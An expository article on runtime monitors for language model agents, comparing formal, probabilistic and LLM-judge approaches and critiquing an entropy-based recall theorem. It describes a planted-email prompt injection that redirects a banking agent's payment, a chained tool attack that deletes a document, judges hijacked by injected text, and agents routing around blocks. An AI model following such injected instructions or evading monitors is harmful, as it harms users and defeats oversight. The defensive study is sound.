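# Formal and probabilistic runtime monitors for detecting attacks on language model agents

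## What a runtime monitor sees and how it decides

A runtime monitor for a language model agent is a program that reads the agent's actions as they occur and returns a verdict on them. If the verdict is bad, the monitor raises an alarm or stops the action before it takes effect. Engineers have used such monitors on ordinary software for decades, and runtime verification, the field that studies them, has a well-developed theory. Agents are harder to monitor because a sentence in an email they read can change what they do next.

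Formal monitors check explicit rules with a precisely defined meaning. Other monitors estimate from data how likely it is that a run is going wrong, or ask a second language model. The usual objection to rules is that attacks vary too much for any fixed list to cover. *Why Formal Monitors Fail* (2026) quantifies this objection using entropy, a measure of how widely attacks spread over different patterns. Judging the objection requires knowing what a monitor observes and how it reaches a verdict from those observations.

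### The agent, its trace and its attackers

A language model produces text. An agent is a language model that can also call tools, which are functions for tasks such as reading a mailbox, searching a database or moving money. The model picks a tool and its arguments, a surrounding program runs the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads, and the model picks again. The ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool results is the trace. Many monitors have access only to the trace and not to the model's internal reasoning.

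*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a banking agent that calls `read_inbox`, `get_transactions` and `send_money`. In the normal run, the inbox holds a supplier's invoice, the transaction lookup returns the supplier's account number as a past counterparty, and the transfer goes to that account. In the attacked run, the inbox holds an email with a planted instruction to "pay the March difference". The lookup returns the same history, but the transfer goes to an account number that appears only in the email.

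The planted email is an indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in third-party data and the agent follows them when it reads the data. In a direct injection, the instructions come through the user's own input. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo* that a language model works directly on text and has no formal way to tell instructions from data, so anyone who can email the user can write into the model's input.

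The AgentDojo benchmark simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, and pairs ordinary user tasks with attacker goals planted in the data. It had 97 tasks and 629 attack cases at release. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 pairings. After each run, fixed code checks the simulated mailbox or bank account to determine whether the attacker succeeded, so scoring does not involve a language model.

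An attacker can also attack without planting text. Suppose someone has taken over a user's account and talks to the agent directly. They ask it to compress a patent application into a ZIP archive to save space, then to delete the original because the archive contains everything, and then to delete all ZIP files because the disk is filling up. Each request looks ordinary, but the last one deletes the only remaining copy of the document.

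That example comes from *STAC* (Sequential Tool Attack Chaining) by Li, He and colleagues (2025). Their benchmark contains 483 such chains of two to six calls. A program first ran each chain in a simulated environment to confirm that it works. Eight agents, including GPT-4.1, carried out the final harmful step in 91.2% of cases on average.

Checking one call at a time misses both attacks. Deleting ZIP files and sending money are both routine, and the user may have asked for the payment. The calls are harmful because of what happened earlier in the trace.

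### Prefixes, verdicts and abstraction

Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. The trace grows while the agent runs, so it helps to treat the monitor as a function on prefixes of the trace. After each event eₖ in a run e₁, e₂, e₃, …, the monitor M returns a verdict M(e₁…eₖ), which can depend on any event so far but not on later ones. The same function can run offline on a recorded trace, which is useful for experiments and audits but too late to prevent an attack.

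A monitor's designer chooses which verdicts it can return. "Satisfied" and "violated" alone don't cover a run in which the agent has just called `read_inbox` and has sent no money. That run hasn't broken any rule about transfers, but it may do so two calls later. Leucker and Schallhart therefore want a third verdict, "inconclusive". A monitor should return "satisfied" or "violated" as soon as no continuation of the run could reverse that verdict, but not before. Their definition also allows verdicts that are probabilities between 0 and 1.

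Monitors seldom read raw events. A call to `send_money` includes an amount, a date, a reference line and perhaps a lot of formatting, but a rule about payees needs only the payee. An abstraction maps raw events to the symbols the monitor reads, and a bad abstraction can make an otherwise good monitor give wrong answers. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) gives an exact condition: whenever two prefixes are identical after abstraction, the correct answer must be the same for both. Otherwise, no monitor that reads only the abstracted events can be right about both.

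In the banking example, an abstraction that keeps only the tool names makes the two runs identical: `read_inbox`, `get_transactions`, `send_money`. No later step in the monitor can then tell them apart. To distinguish the runs, the abstraction must keep the recipient of the transfer and the account numbers that the lookup returned. It must also preserve where each account number came from, because the attacker's number also appears in the trace, inside an email.

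If the bank offers scheduled payments alongside `send_money`, the abstraction also has to map both to "transfer", or an attacker can use the unmapped one to get around the rule. Schneider (2000) made the same observation in *Enforceable Security Policies* about a rule against sending messages after reading files. There may be many ways to send a message, some of them deep in the system, and whoever writes the rule has to find them all.

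### From a rule to an automaton

Here is a candidate rule for the bank: the agent may transfer money only to an account that has already appeared in the account records. To make this precise enough for a machine, one can write it in temporal logic, a language for stating what must hold before, after or throughout a sequence of events. Fix a single account and call it A. Let □ mean "at every point in the run" and ◆ mean "now or at some earlier point". The rule for A is then

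□ (transfer_A → ◆ known_A)

In words, whenever the agent makes a transfer to A, A has appeared in the records by then. The symbol known_A becomes true when a transaction lookup returns A as a sender or recipient. A mention of A in an email body doesn't make it true.

The formula translates into a finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of finitely many states and updates its state at each event. A monitor that works this way is called a finite-state monitor. Three states are enough for account A.

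| Current state | Records show A | Agent calls a transfer to A | Any other event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen (start) | go to Seen | go to Violated | stay | inconclusive |
| Seen | stay | stay | stay | satisfied |
| Violated | stay | stay | stay | violated |

On the honest trace, with the supplier's account as A, the machine stays in Unseen when the invoice arrives. It moves to Seen when the lookup returns the supplier among past counterparties. The transfer doesn't change the state, and no later event can break the rule for this account. On the attacked trace, with the attacker's account as A, the email leaves the machine in Unseen because an email is not an account record. The lookup returns the usual history, which doesn't include A, so the machine is still in Unseen when the agent calls `send_money`. That call moves the machine to Violated, where it stays.

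Such tables can be generated automatically. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart give a procedure that translates any formula of linear temporal logic, the standard version of the language, into a deterministic machine with the three verdicts. The machine has the fewest states possible and reaches its verdict at the earliest prefix that determines it. They tested the procedure on a well-known collection of specification patterns, and almost all of the resulting machines had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined. Running one takes a table lookup per event.

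### Payees nobody listed in advance

The table tracks one fixed account, but a monitor also has to handle accounts that can't be listed in advance, such as the attacker's and those of new suppliers, which appear in the records all the time. Running a separate machine for each of the bank's existing payees would not cover these accounts. Merging those machines into one would also be a bad idea, because each account is either seen or unseen, so 30 accounts would need 2³⁰ states, a little over a billion.

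What the monitor needs is storage. It keeps a set K of known payees, empty at the start. When a lookup returns account numbers, it adds them to K. When the agent calls a transfer to some account p, the monitor checks whether p is in K. No number of states fixed in advance can replace the set, because K can grow as large as the records do. The logic has to grow along with it, and gets a variable that ranges over accounts:

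□ ∀p (transfer(p) → ◆ known_payee(p))

This is first-order temporal logic, which extends temporal logic with statements of the form "for every p" about the data in the events. Kekatos and colleagues write their payee rule in a metric version, which can also express time limits ("a consent less than 24 hours old"), and use the existing monitoring program MonPoly.

Schneider's automata may have infinitely many states, but he did not think a monitor's potential need for unbounded storage mattered much in practice, because the security policies that real systems enforce need only modest amounts of memory. Storing a set of account numbers, for example, takes little memory.

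An ordinary programmer could write the check with K in ten lines of Python without a logical formula, as Kekatos and colleagues concede. They favor the formula because it separates the policy from the code that enforces it. They say a reader can inspect one line with a fixed meaning, and the same engine can run the next policy too. Their argument concerns auditability, the ease with which an outsider can reproduce and check a verdict, and gives no reason to expect the formula to catch more attacks than the Python would.

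### A rule, a probability or a judge

Stop the attacked run just before `send_money` executes and ask what different monitors would do with the same prefix.

The payee rule returns "violated" and gives the reason that the account is absent from the records. It would return the same verdict if the user were paying a new plumber for the first time, because it checks only whether the account is in K, not whether the payment is suspicious.

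A probabilistic monitor estimates the chance that the run is heading for harm and raises an alarm when the estimate crosses a threshold. In an invented example, an operator has collected 40 past runs in which an account number arrived by email, matched nothing in the records and then received a transfer, and 30 of them were attacks. The estimate is 30/40 = 0.75, so with a threshold of 0.6 the monitor raises an alarm. For transfers to known payees the estimate might be 2/200 = 0.01, and the monitor raises no alarm. The estimate can also take into account the size of the payment or whether the user mentioned a plumber, so a payment to a plumber need not get the same estimate as a payment to an attacker. Somebody has to supply the examples and choose the threshold. A learned monitor is one whose decision rule was fitted to example traces, whether or not it produces a probability.

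An LLM judge is a language model prompted to assess whether an action or trace is harmful. Its appeal is that it may catch attacks for which no one has written a rule or collected examples. Given the attacked run, for instance, it may detect that the user never mentioned any March difference. Its weakness is that it also reads the attacker's text. Debenedetti and colleagues refused to score AgentDojo with a language model because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the evaluator. This concern applies at least as strongly to a judge that guards a live agent and reads the same poisoned inbox.

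A judge may also return a score instead of a yes or no. Li and colleagues grade their attacks with a judge that rates, among other things, how far the agent has moved toward the attacker's goal, on a scale from −3 to 3. Turning such a score into an alarm would require a threshold, as with a probability, but a given score need not correspond to any particular frequency of attacks.

A monitor can be both formal and probabilistic. It is formal if its verdict follows from an explicit specification with defined semantics, and that specification can be about probabilities. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, lists probabilistic temporal logic among the languages for stating an agent's safety properties. A specification in that logic can require, for instance, that the chance of an unapproved transfer stay below 1%. If the agent is modeled as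 a Markov chain, which assigns fixed probabilities to the next step from each state, a program can calculate whether the requirement holds.

In *On Probabilistic Monitorability*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues work through a small Markov chain with three states and the actions a, b and c. The property requires that a run not begin with b, and that if it begins with a, another a follows. The first action is c with probability 0.6. Otherwise it is a, which leads to one of two other states with probability 0.2 each. A second a follows with probability 0.5 from one of these states and 0.3 from the other. The property therefore holds with probability 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.76. This figure is as exact as an automaton's verdict, but it applies to the real system only if the chain describes that system accurately, which is very uncertain for an agent.

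They also prove that soundness and probabilistic soundness are equivalent. A monitor is sound if its verdicts are never wrong on any trace. It is probabilistically sound if, for every Markov chain, the probability that it accepts a run is at most the probability that the property holds, and the probability that it rejects a run is at most the probability that the property is violated. Modeling the system as random therefore doesn't allow a monitor to be wrong on some traces if the guarantee must hold for every chain.

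### Recall and false positives

Most monitors for agents sometimes miss attacks or flag harmless runs. Recall is the share of attacks that a monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. Suppose testers replay 20 attacked runs and 200 harmless ones, and the monitor flags 15 of the attacked runs and 10 of the harmless ones. Its recall is 15/20 = 75% and its false-positive rate is 10/200 = 5%. Raising the threshold lowers both numbers. The monitor might then flag 9 attacked runs and 2 harmless ones, for a recall of 45% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

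A rule has no such setting to adjust. To trade missed attacks against false alarms, someone has to rewrite it, for example by letting small payments to new payees through. Kekatos and colleagues tried the payee rule without this exception on recorded AgentDojo banking runs, and it flagged 403 of 576 successful attacks and 6 of 25 harmless runs. The plumber problem therefore occurs in recorded runs too, though 25 is a small sample.

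Recall also depends on which attacks the testers chose. If every attack in the test sends money to an unknown account, the payee rule could score 100%, but it would still miss an attacker who has the agent change the account password or email the bank statements to a stranger. A monitor's coverage is the range of attacks it can recognise, given what it observes and what its rules or training address. A monitor can have high recall on a narrow set of attacks and still have poor coverage, and much of the dispute over fixed rules is about how narrow the test sets are.

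### Detecting an attack and stopping it

A correct verdict is not enough to prevent harm, so Ferrando lists the conditions a monitor needs to do so. Every action with an effect must pass through a point where the monitor can hold it back. The monitor must decide before the action goes ahead, using an accurate record of which earlier actions completed. It must reject every action that would break the policy, and the action must not go through if the monitor rejects it or crashes. The guarantee fails if even one tool bypasses the checkpoint or if the monitor lets actions proceed when it times out.

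Blocking also changes what the trace means, because the trace can now include actions that were attempted but never happened. Suppose the monitor blocks the transfer to the attacker. No money has moved, but the attempt still leaves the automaton in its Violated state, which has no exit. If the operator's policy is to block whenever the verdict is "violated", the agent can't pay the real supplier afterwards either, which is sometimes what an operator wants. Ferrando's alternative is a gate that checks only whether the current request is acceptable given what has really happened, with a separate audit monitor that records the attempt. Resetting the automaton after each block is risky because it may also erase approvals or revocations that later decisions depend on.

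An agent may also react to a block by trying something else. Dantas and colleagues report a study on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer transactions under a company policy. Even when 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, agents in most settings completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other ways to do something unsafe. This is a single study, and the survey says it needs replication. Still, it is a good reason not to treat detection rates from recorded traces as prevention rates, since the agent in a recording can't react to being blocked.

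Schneider proved in 2000 that a monitor that watches the steps of a run and can respond only by halting it can enforce only safety properties. This limit holds even if the monitor is perfect and has full control over whether the run continues. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happen, so every run that violates it has a finite prefix after which no later step can repair the violation.

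The proof uses three limits on this kind of monitor. First, the monitor sees only one run at a time, so the policy has to be a condition on single runs. This alone excludes strict policies on information flow, since whether a secret influenced a message depends on what the message would have been in other runs. Second, the monitor can't see future steps and the run may end at any moment, so it has to reject a prefix that violates the policy even if later steps could bring the run back into compliance. Third, if it rejects a run, it has to do so after finitely many steps.

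The payee rule is a safety property because a transfer to an unknown account is a violation that happens at a definite moment. "The agent eventually pays every approved invoice" is not a safety property, because the agent could still pay later no matter how long it has delayed, and halting it would not get the invoice paid. Halting can't enforce some safety properties either. If the policy requires the agent to respond to a fraud alert within ten minutes, the deadline will still pass after the agent is stopped. Later researchers showed that a monitor that can insert or suppress actions can enforce some policies beyond safety, but it then has to act on the agent's behalf rather than just stop it.

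A monitor that only reports can handle a wider range of properties. Bauer and colleagues show that a monitor can reach a useful verdict on all safety properties and some others. For example, if the agent must eventually pay a single approved invoice, the monitor can return "satisfied" as soon as the agent pays, but it can never return "violated", because the agent might still pay later.

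## An earlier comparison on operating-system programs

In the 1990s, security researchers who monitored Unix programs through their system calls faced a similar choice between written rules and learned models. A system call is a running program's request to the core of the operating system, for instance to open a file, send data over a network or start another program. A program can do little damage without system calls, so the ordered list of its calls is a natural thing to monitor, like an agent's tool calls.

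Some researchers built detectors that looked for known patterns of attack, and others wrote formal specifications of the calls and arguments that a program may use. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) wanted to avoid writing either attack patterns or specifications. They recorded normal runs of a program and treated anything that didn't occur in those runs as suspicious. They ignored the calls' arguments and watched only programs with full system privileges, which can do the most harm and have a narrower, more stable range of behavior than human users.

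### Listing what normal runs do

Take a program that copies a file in chunks, with this normal run:

open, read, write, read, write, close

Slide a window of three calls along it and write down each window: open–read–write, read–write–read, write–read–write and read–write–close. Those four entries are the whole model. A run on a smaller file, open, read, write, close, contains only the first and last entries, so it raises no alarm even though nobody recorded such a run. Now suppose an attacker makes the program start a shell after its first read:

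open, read, exec, write, close

None of this run's three windows is on the list. A single foreign call changes every window that contains it, so mismatches tend to cluster.

The detector only has to store the last two calls to check the list, so it is a finite-state monitor. It is also a learned monitor, because the list comes from example runs.

The 1996 version was slightly looser than this toy example. It stored pairs of calls at set distances, such as "write can come two places after open", so it could accept a window that had never occurred if every pair inside it had occurred somewhere. *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) used whole windows instead, which separated attacks from normal runs better on some of the data.

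Forrest and colleagues tested the pair version mainly on sendmail, a large mail program. They sent 112 artificial messages that varied in length, content and delivery, which produced over 1.5 million system calls. With windows of six calls, the database contained only about 1,500 pairs, and almost no new ones appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Ordinary runs of other programs differed from this database, with mismatches in about 5% of the pairs for a web server and 32% for a file-transfer program.

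The attacks differed less from normal. With windows of eleven, two kinds of attack on sendmail produced mismatches of 1.7% to 5.3%, an attack on the printing program lpr 2.2%, and an attack through an old mail alias only 0.3%. A harmless fault, in which two accounts forwarded mail to each other endlessly, produced 2.3%. No single cutoff would flag all the attacks without also flagging the mail loop. The 1996 experiments also provide little evidence of how often the method would raise false alarms in daily use, because the normal messages were artificial and the researchers set no threshold.

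### Four models on the same data

In 1999, Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, in *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls*, asked whether a more sophisticated model of the same calls would do better. They compared four methods:

- The sequence list works like the toy example, with windows of six or ten calls. It raises an alarm when enough of the last 20 windows are missing from the list.
- The frequency method also counts a window as a mismatch if it makes up less than 0.001% of the training data. For lpr at MIT, that means a window seen five times or fewer in over half a million.
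- The induced rules predict the last call in a window from some of the earlier ones. A program called RIPPER finds them, an approach that Lee, Stolfo and Chan (1997), in *Learning Patterns from Unix Process Execution Traces for Intrusion Detection*, had tried on sendmail. Breaking a high-confidence rule counts as a mismatch.
- The hidden Markov model assigns probabilities to calls.

A hidden Markov model describes a process that moves between unobserved states and produces a visible output at each step. A model of the file copier could have two hidden states, Copying and Finishing. In Copying, the program almost always calls read or write. After each call, it stays in Copying with probability 0.9 and moves to Finishing with probability 0.1. In Finishing, it almost always calls close. The monitor observes the calls and infers which states could have produced them.

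With a cutoff of 0.001, a close after a write would pass, because it needs only a change of state with probability 0.1 followed by a very likely call. An exec might have a probability of 0.00001 in either state, so it would be flagged. Warrender and colleagues applied their models in this way, keeping track of every state the program could be in. Most models had 40 states, roughly one per distinct system call, and so about 3,200 probabilities. Training started from mostly random values and adjusted them over many passes until the normal traces became likely.

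These probabilities measure how typical a call is in normal runs. Unlike the 0.75 in the banking example, they don't estimate the chance of an attack, because the training data contained no attacks.

The test data were much more realistic than in 1996. Most of the normal traces came from computers in everyday use.

| Program | Normal traces | System calls in them | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| lpr (printing), MIT | 2,703 | 2.9 million | symbolic link |
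| lpr, University of New Mexico | 4,298 | 2.0 million | symbolic link |
| named (internet name server) | 27 | 9.2 million | buffer overflow |
| xlock (screen lock) | 72 | 16.9 million | buffer overflow |
| login | 12 | 8,894 | Trojan program |
| ps (process listing) | 24 | 6,144 | Trojan program |
| inetd (starts network services) | 3 | 541 | denial of service |
| stide (the sequence-list detector itself) | 13,726 | 15.6 million | denial of service |
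| sendmail | 71,760 | 44.5 million | none |

The researchers counted an attack as detected if the alarm went off at any point in it. For normal data, they counted every decision separately, because a name server that runs for a month could raise many false alarms. Their false-positive rate is therefore the share of windows or calls that raised a false alarm, not the share of harmless runs that did. A typical trace had on the order of a thousand calls, so a rate of 0.001 would mean roughly one false alarm per trace, and they wanted rates well below that.

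They then picked a threshold for each method that detected over 95% of attacks on average, or came as close as possible. The sequence list, the frequency method and the hidden Markov models each detected 96.9% of attacks and missed two of the nine login attacks. The induced rules detected 95.3% and missed three. The login attacks were a hard test because in some of the Trojan traces an ordinary user logged in through the altered program without using its back door.

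Because the methods detected attacks about equally well, the comparison depended on false alarms. The frequency method was consistently worse than the others, and none of the other three was best on every program. The hidden Markov models had the best average accuracy, but the way mismatches were counted favored them, since one odd call gives them one mismatch but can give the sequence list six. Results differed much more between programs than between methods, and false-alarm rates spanned several orders of magnitude. Results were worst for sendmail and the New Mexico lpr data. Sendmail is a complicated program, and the New Mexico data covered fifteen months of changing users and network settings, compared with two weeks at MIT.

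The frequency method did badly because a few windows dominate some traces. Printing a long document repeats read and write so often that everything else the program does looks rare, including normal behavior.

The hidden Markov models took about two months to train on the largest data set, while the other methods took a few hours each. On the rest, except the smallest, the hidden Markov models took days and the other methods took minutes. On lpr, randomly initialized models used most of their states to model the read–write loop and were less likely to detect the attack. Accuracy improved after the researchers built that loop into the models by hand.

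Warrender and colleagues concluded that the choice of what to monitor matters more than the choice of model. They called their comparisons suggestive rather than statistical tests, and with so few programs, one more data set might have changed the ranking of the models. The large gap between programs and the computation needed for training don't depend on that ranking.

### An automaton that knows where calls come from

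Fixed windows forget everything older than the window. Suppose a server has one routine that reads a local file (open, read, read, read, close) and another that relays network data (accept, read, read, read, send). An attacker gets the server to read the file and send it out:

open, read, read, read, send

Windows of three raise no alarm, because the first two windows occur in the file routine and the last occurs in the relay routine. A window of five would detect this attack, but it would miss a similar one if both routines did ten reads.

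In *A fast automaton-based method for detecting anomalous program behaviors*, Sekar, Bendre and colleagues (2001) instead learned a finite automaton from normal runs. Its states are places in the program's code, and its transitions are the system calls made between them. In the server example, the two routines call read from different lines. The automaton has a transition from the file-reading line to the line that closes the file, but none to the line that sends data, so it flags the attack.

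The automaton also handles loops better. If the file is short and needs only one read, the run is open, read, close. The sequence list doesn't contain that window, so it raises a false alarm, whereas the automaton already has both transitions and accepts the run. Sekar and colleagues report that the automaton takes up a few kilobytes for a typical program, needs constant time per call and reduces false alarms without missing more attacks. It also needs less training.

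*The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 2008) reviewed a decade of this research and attributed the improvement to the code locations. Without them, a learned automaton didn't detect attacks much better or raise far fewer false alarms. This fits the 1999 conclusion, since the gain came from observing something new about each call. Other researchers skipped the training runs and derived the automaton from the program's code. That removes false alarms caused by incomplete training, but also allows code paths that normal users never take and attackers often use.

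Later work showed that attackers who know what a monitor considers normal can sometimes disguise an attack as a normal sequence of calls.

The information in each call still matters in current research. Tao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Resource-Aware Behavior Reconstruction and Hierarchical Semantic Learning Framework*, note that a raw trace interleaves calls from several processes, so neighboring calls may be unrelated. They regrouped the calls by the file, network connection or other resource involved and collected a new data set that keeps the arguments, with 1,309 harmless samples and 329 malicious ones. For a simple classifier that compares each run with the most similar training runs, regrouping raised recall from 34% to 76% with windows of four and cut the false-positive rate from 23% to 5%. For a stronger classifier based on decision trees, recall rose only from 79.6% to 80.4%.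 So a better model can make up for some of the disorder in the data, at least when it has labeled attacks to learn from.

### From system calls to tool calls

The lesson about observation also applies to language model agents. Tool names alone can't distinguish the honest banking run from the attacked one, so a hidden Markov model given only those names would do no better than a sequence list, even after two months of training.

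The warning about rare behavior also applies to agents. If an agent spends most of its time reading email, a legitimate bank transfer will look unusual. A profile of normal behavior built at one organization may also not work at another. According to the 2008 review, only 29% of the distinct sequences in MIT's lpr profile also appeared in New Mexico's, though both sites ran the same program.

Language model agents are much less likely to have the regularity that made the sequence list work. Forrest and colleagues expected normal runs to be consistent because most programs have fixed code, with system calls at fixed places. A language model chooses its calls based on the user's request and whatever it has just read. With 20 tools there are 8,000 possible windows of three calls, and a new request can produce a harmless window that appeared in no training run. The sendmail model in the 1999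 comparison also had 2.3 million calls to learn from, while a single agent run may have only a handful. An agent that reconciles the same accounts every night might be regular enough for a sequence list, but a general office assistant probably isn't.

Code locations don't help either, because in the simplest agent design every tool call comes from the same few lines of the surrounding program, whatever the model is trying to do. A monitor's designer also can't derive the permitted sequences from source code, because the model's choices aren't written there. Here agents resemble human users more than programs, and Forrest and colleagues note that earlier detectors based on user behavior drew criticism for their many false alarms. The 1996 method was also unlikely to catch an intruder who had taken over someone else's account, as happens in the attack that deletes the only copy of a patent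 application.

The other big difference is that an agent monitor often has to check a call's arguments, since the recipient may be the only thing wrong with a payment. System-call monitors could ignore arguments and still catch many attacks, because breaking into a program often disturbs the order of its calls. In one system that the review describes, adding arguments improved detection but made the monitor 4 to 10 times slower.

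Adding the raw arguments to a sequence list would not work, because almost every payment has a new amount or date and would count as unseen. The designer could instead replace each recipient with "known" or "unknown". The list would then flag the attacked run, which ends in a transfer to an unknown account, unless a normal run contained the same sequence. For example, if one training run included a first payment to a plumber after the same two lookups, the list would also accept the attacker's transfer.

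## The argument that diverse attacks defeat a fixed rule set

People usually write a rule after they have seen or imagined an attack, so a fixed rule set may miss attacks that nobody has seen or imagined. Intrusion detection research gives good grounds for this worry. Lee and Xiang's *Information-Theoretic Measures for Anomaly Detection* describes two evaluations that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran in 1998 and 1999. Most of the research systems looked for signatures of known attacks, and most of the intrusions they missed in 1998 were new attacks. The researchers then added modules for the attacks they had missed, but in 1999 their systems missed many of that year's new attacks.

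In *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, Ruiyang Zhang states this worry as a theorem about agents. The theorem gives an upper bound on the recall of n fixed rules, and Zhang concludes that if attacks are diverse enough, no rule set of manageable size can catch many of them. The theorem holds under two assumptions, but these fail for many of the rules most worth writing, and some of the conclusions Zhang draws from the theorem are false.

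### Patterns, entropy and C(n)

Every rule Zhang considers forbids a particular call within k calls after a particular trigger. (The formula printed in the paper lacks a negation and would require the call, but the text makes the intention clear.) The trigger and the forbidden call make up an attack pattern, such as "`get_transactions`, then `send_money` within five calls" or "`read_inbox`, then `update_password` within five calls".

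An attack distribution gives each pattern a probability, namely the share of attacks that follow it. Call these probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₘ, with the largest first. The entropy of the distribution, with all logarithms to base 2, is

H = p₁ log(1/p₁) + p₂ log(1/p₂) + … + pₘ log(1/pₘ)

The entropy H measures, in bits, how widely attacks spread over the patterns. If every attack follows the same pattern, H is 0. If eight patterns are equally common, H is log 8 = 3, which is also the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out which of the eight an attack follows. For m patterns, H is at most log m, and it reaches that maximum only when all m are equally common.

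C(n) is the total probability of the n commonest patterns:

C(n) = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Suppose testers collect attacks that fall into 64 patterns, and an operator can maintain only eight rules. If the attacks are concentrated, one pattern might account for 937 of 1,000 attacks, with each of the other 63 occurring once. If they are dispersed, all 64 patterns are equally common.

| | Concentrated | Dispersed |
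|---|---|---|
| Share of the commonest pattern | 93.7% | 1.6% |
| Share of each other pattern | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Entropy H | 0.72 bits | 6 bits |
| C(8) | 94.4% | 12.5% |

The theorem is that n rules have a recall of at most C(n). With eight rules, the operator could catch 94.4% of attacks in the concentrated case but only one in eight in the dispersed case.

Suppose each rule matches exactly one pattern and each attack belongs to exactly one pattern. Then n rules cover at most n patterns, and recall is the sum of the probabilities of the covered patterns. This sum is at most C(n), the sum of the n largest probabilities. An operator reaches this maximum by writing rules for the n most common patterns.

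If all m patterns are equally common, C(n) is n/m. Under the same two assumptions, collecting more data would help the operator choose which patterns to cover but would not raise the ceiling. This is what Zhang means by calling the failure structural.

### Entropy is a poor guide to C(n)

The proof establishes the ceiling C(n) without using entropy. The argument uses entropy only in the further claim that high entropy makes C(n) small, which is not true in general.

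Suppose one attack pattern has a probability of 90% and the other 10% is spread evenly over 1,024 patterns. The common pattern contributes 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.14 bits, to the entropy, and the rare ones together contribute 0.1 × log₂(10,240), or about 1.33 bits. Most of the 1.47-bit total comes from patterns that are each very rare, even though a single rule for the common pattern would catch 90% of attacks.

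This example refutes the paper's corollary that C(n) is at most n/(n + 1) if H is at least log(n + 1). For n = 1, the corollary implies that a single rule can catch at most half of all attacks when the entropy is at least one bit. Here the entropy is above one bit and the rule catches 90%.

The corollary also fails for eight rules. Suppose eight patterns share 90% of attacks equally and 56 others equally share the remaining 10%. The entropy is 3.75 bits, well above log 9 = 3.17, so by the corollary C(8) should be at most 8/9, or 88.9%, but it is 90%. A weaker part of the corollary does hold. Entropy can exceed log n only if there are more than n patterns, so n rules that match one pattern each must miss some attacks, though possibly a very small share.

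A correct inequality also has to take into account m, the total number of patterns. To derive it, write C for C(n) and split the question "which pattern is this attack?" into two. First ask whether the attack follows one of the n commonest patterns. The answer is yes with probability C, so its entropy is

h(C) = C log(1/C) + (1 − C) log(1/(1 − C))

which is called the binary entropy of C. Then ask which pattern it is within its group. The first group has n patterns, so the entropy within it is at most log n. The second has m − n patterns, so the entropy within it is at most log(m − n). Weighting each group by its probability gives

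H ≤ h(C) + C log n + (1 − C) log(m − n)

The two sides are equal when the patterns within each group are equally common. This bound is a version of Fano's inequality, which limits how often a guesser can be right. Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, give it for a guesser who may submit a list of n guesses, much like an operator who may write n rules. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) proves a slightly looser form with the same split into two questions.

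The inequality gives these limits for 64 patterns and eight rules:

| C(8) | Highest possible entropy |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 6.00 bits |
| 50% | 5.40 bits |
| 75% | 4.51 bits |
| 90% | 3.75 bits |

Entropy guarantees a low C(8) only when it is very close to its maximum of 6 bits. At 5.4 bits, the best eight rules might still catch half of all attacks. If the number of patterns is unknown, entropy alone doesn't guarantee a low C(n), however high it is, because a long enough tail of rare patterns can produce any entropy with only a small share of the attacks.

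Poor coverage implies high entropy. If C(8) is 25%, no single pattern can have a probability above 25%, so the entropy must be at least log 4 = 2 bits.

Low entropy does guarantee a common pattern. H is the average of log(1/pᵢ) over attacks, and none of these terms is smaller than log(1/p₁). So H is at least log(1/p₁), and p₁ is at least 2 to the power −H. When H is below one bit, p₁ exceeds 50%. Sason and Verdú also list a tighter bound for this range, p₁ ≥ 1 − H/2. At half a bit, the first bound guarantees that one pattern accounts for at least 71% of attacks, and the second raises this to 75%.

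Zhang also concludes that C(n) exceeds 50% when H is below one bit, but the proof has a gap. Zhang correctly shows that H is at least h(C), so h(C) must be below 1, and then infers that C is above 50%. But binary entropy is symmetric, so h(10%) and h(90%) are both about 0.47. The argument that uses the largest probability closes the gap.

Zhang then claims that "any FSA monitor" (finite-state automaton monitor) does better than random when entropy is below one bit. This doesn't follow, because C(n) describes the best possible set of n rules. Eight rules for patterns that attackers never use would catch nothing, however low the entropy. In Zhang's own measurements, the eight tested rules caught only 31% and 25% of attacks for two models with entropies below one bit.

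### One rule can cover many patterns

The proof requires each rule to match only one pattern. Zhang justifies this by saying that no two rules detect the same pattern, but even if that is true, one rule could still match many patterns.

Even a rule of Zhang's own form can match several patterns, because his definition lets a trigger be a set of alternatives. Suppose half of all attacks check the balance and then send money, and the other half look up an account number and then send money. These are two patterns, so C(1) is 50%. But a single rule with the trigger "balance check or account lookup" catches both, so its recall is 100%.

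The same definition allows patterns to overlap, but the proof treats different patterns as mutually exclusive. If an agent reads the inbox, checks the balance and sends money, the run contains both "inbox, then transfer" and "balance, then transfer". A rule for either pattern catches this run, whichever one the testers file it under.

The number of rules isn't a meaningful limit for finite-state monitors in general, because a single automaton can replace several that run side by side if its state records the state of each. A list of 1,024 patterns then becomes one monitor, though perhaps a large one. Even a tiny automaton can have perfect recall if it raises an alarm at every tool call, but it is useless because it also flags every harmless run. Any limit on the recall of all finite-state monitors would therefore have to account for false alarms, and harmless runs aren't part of the theorem.

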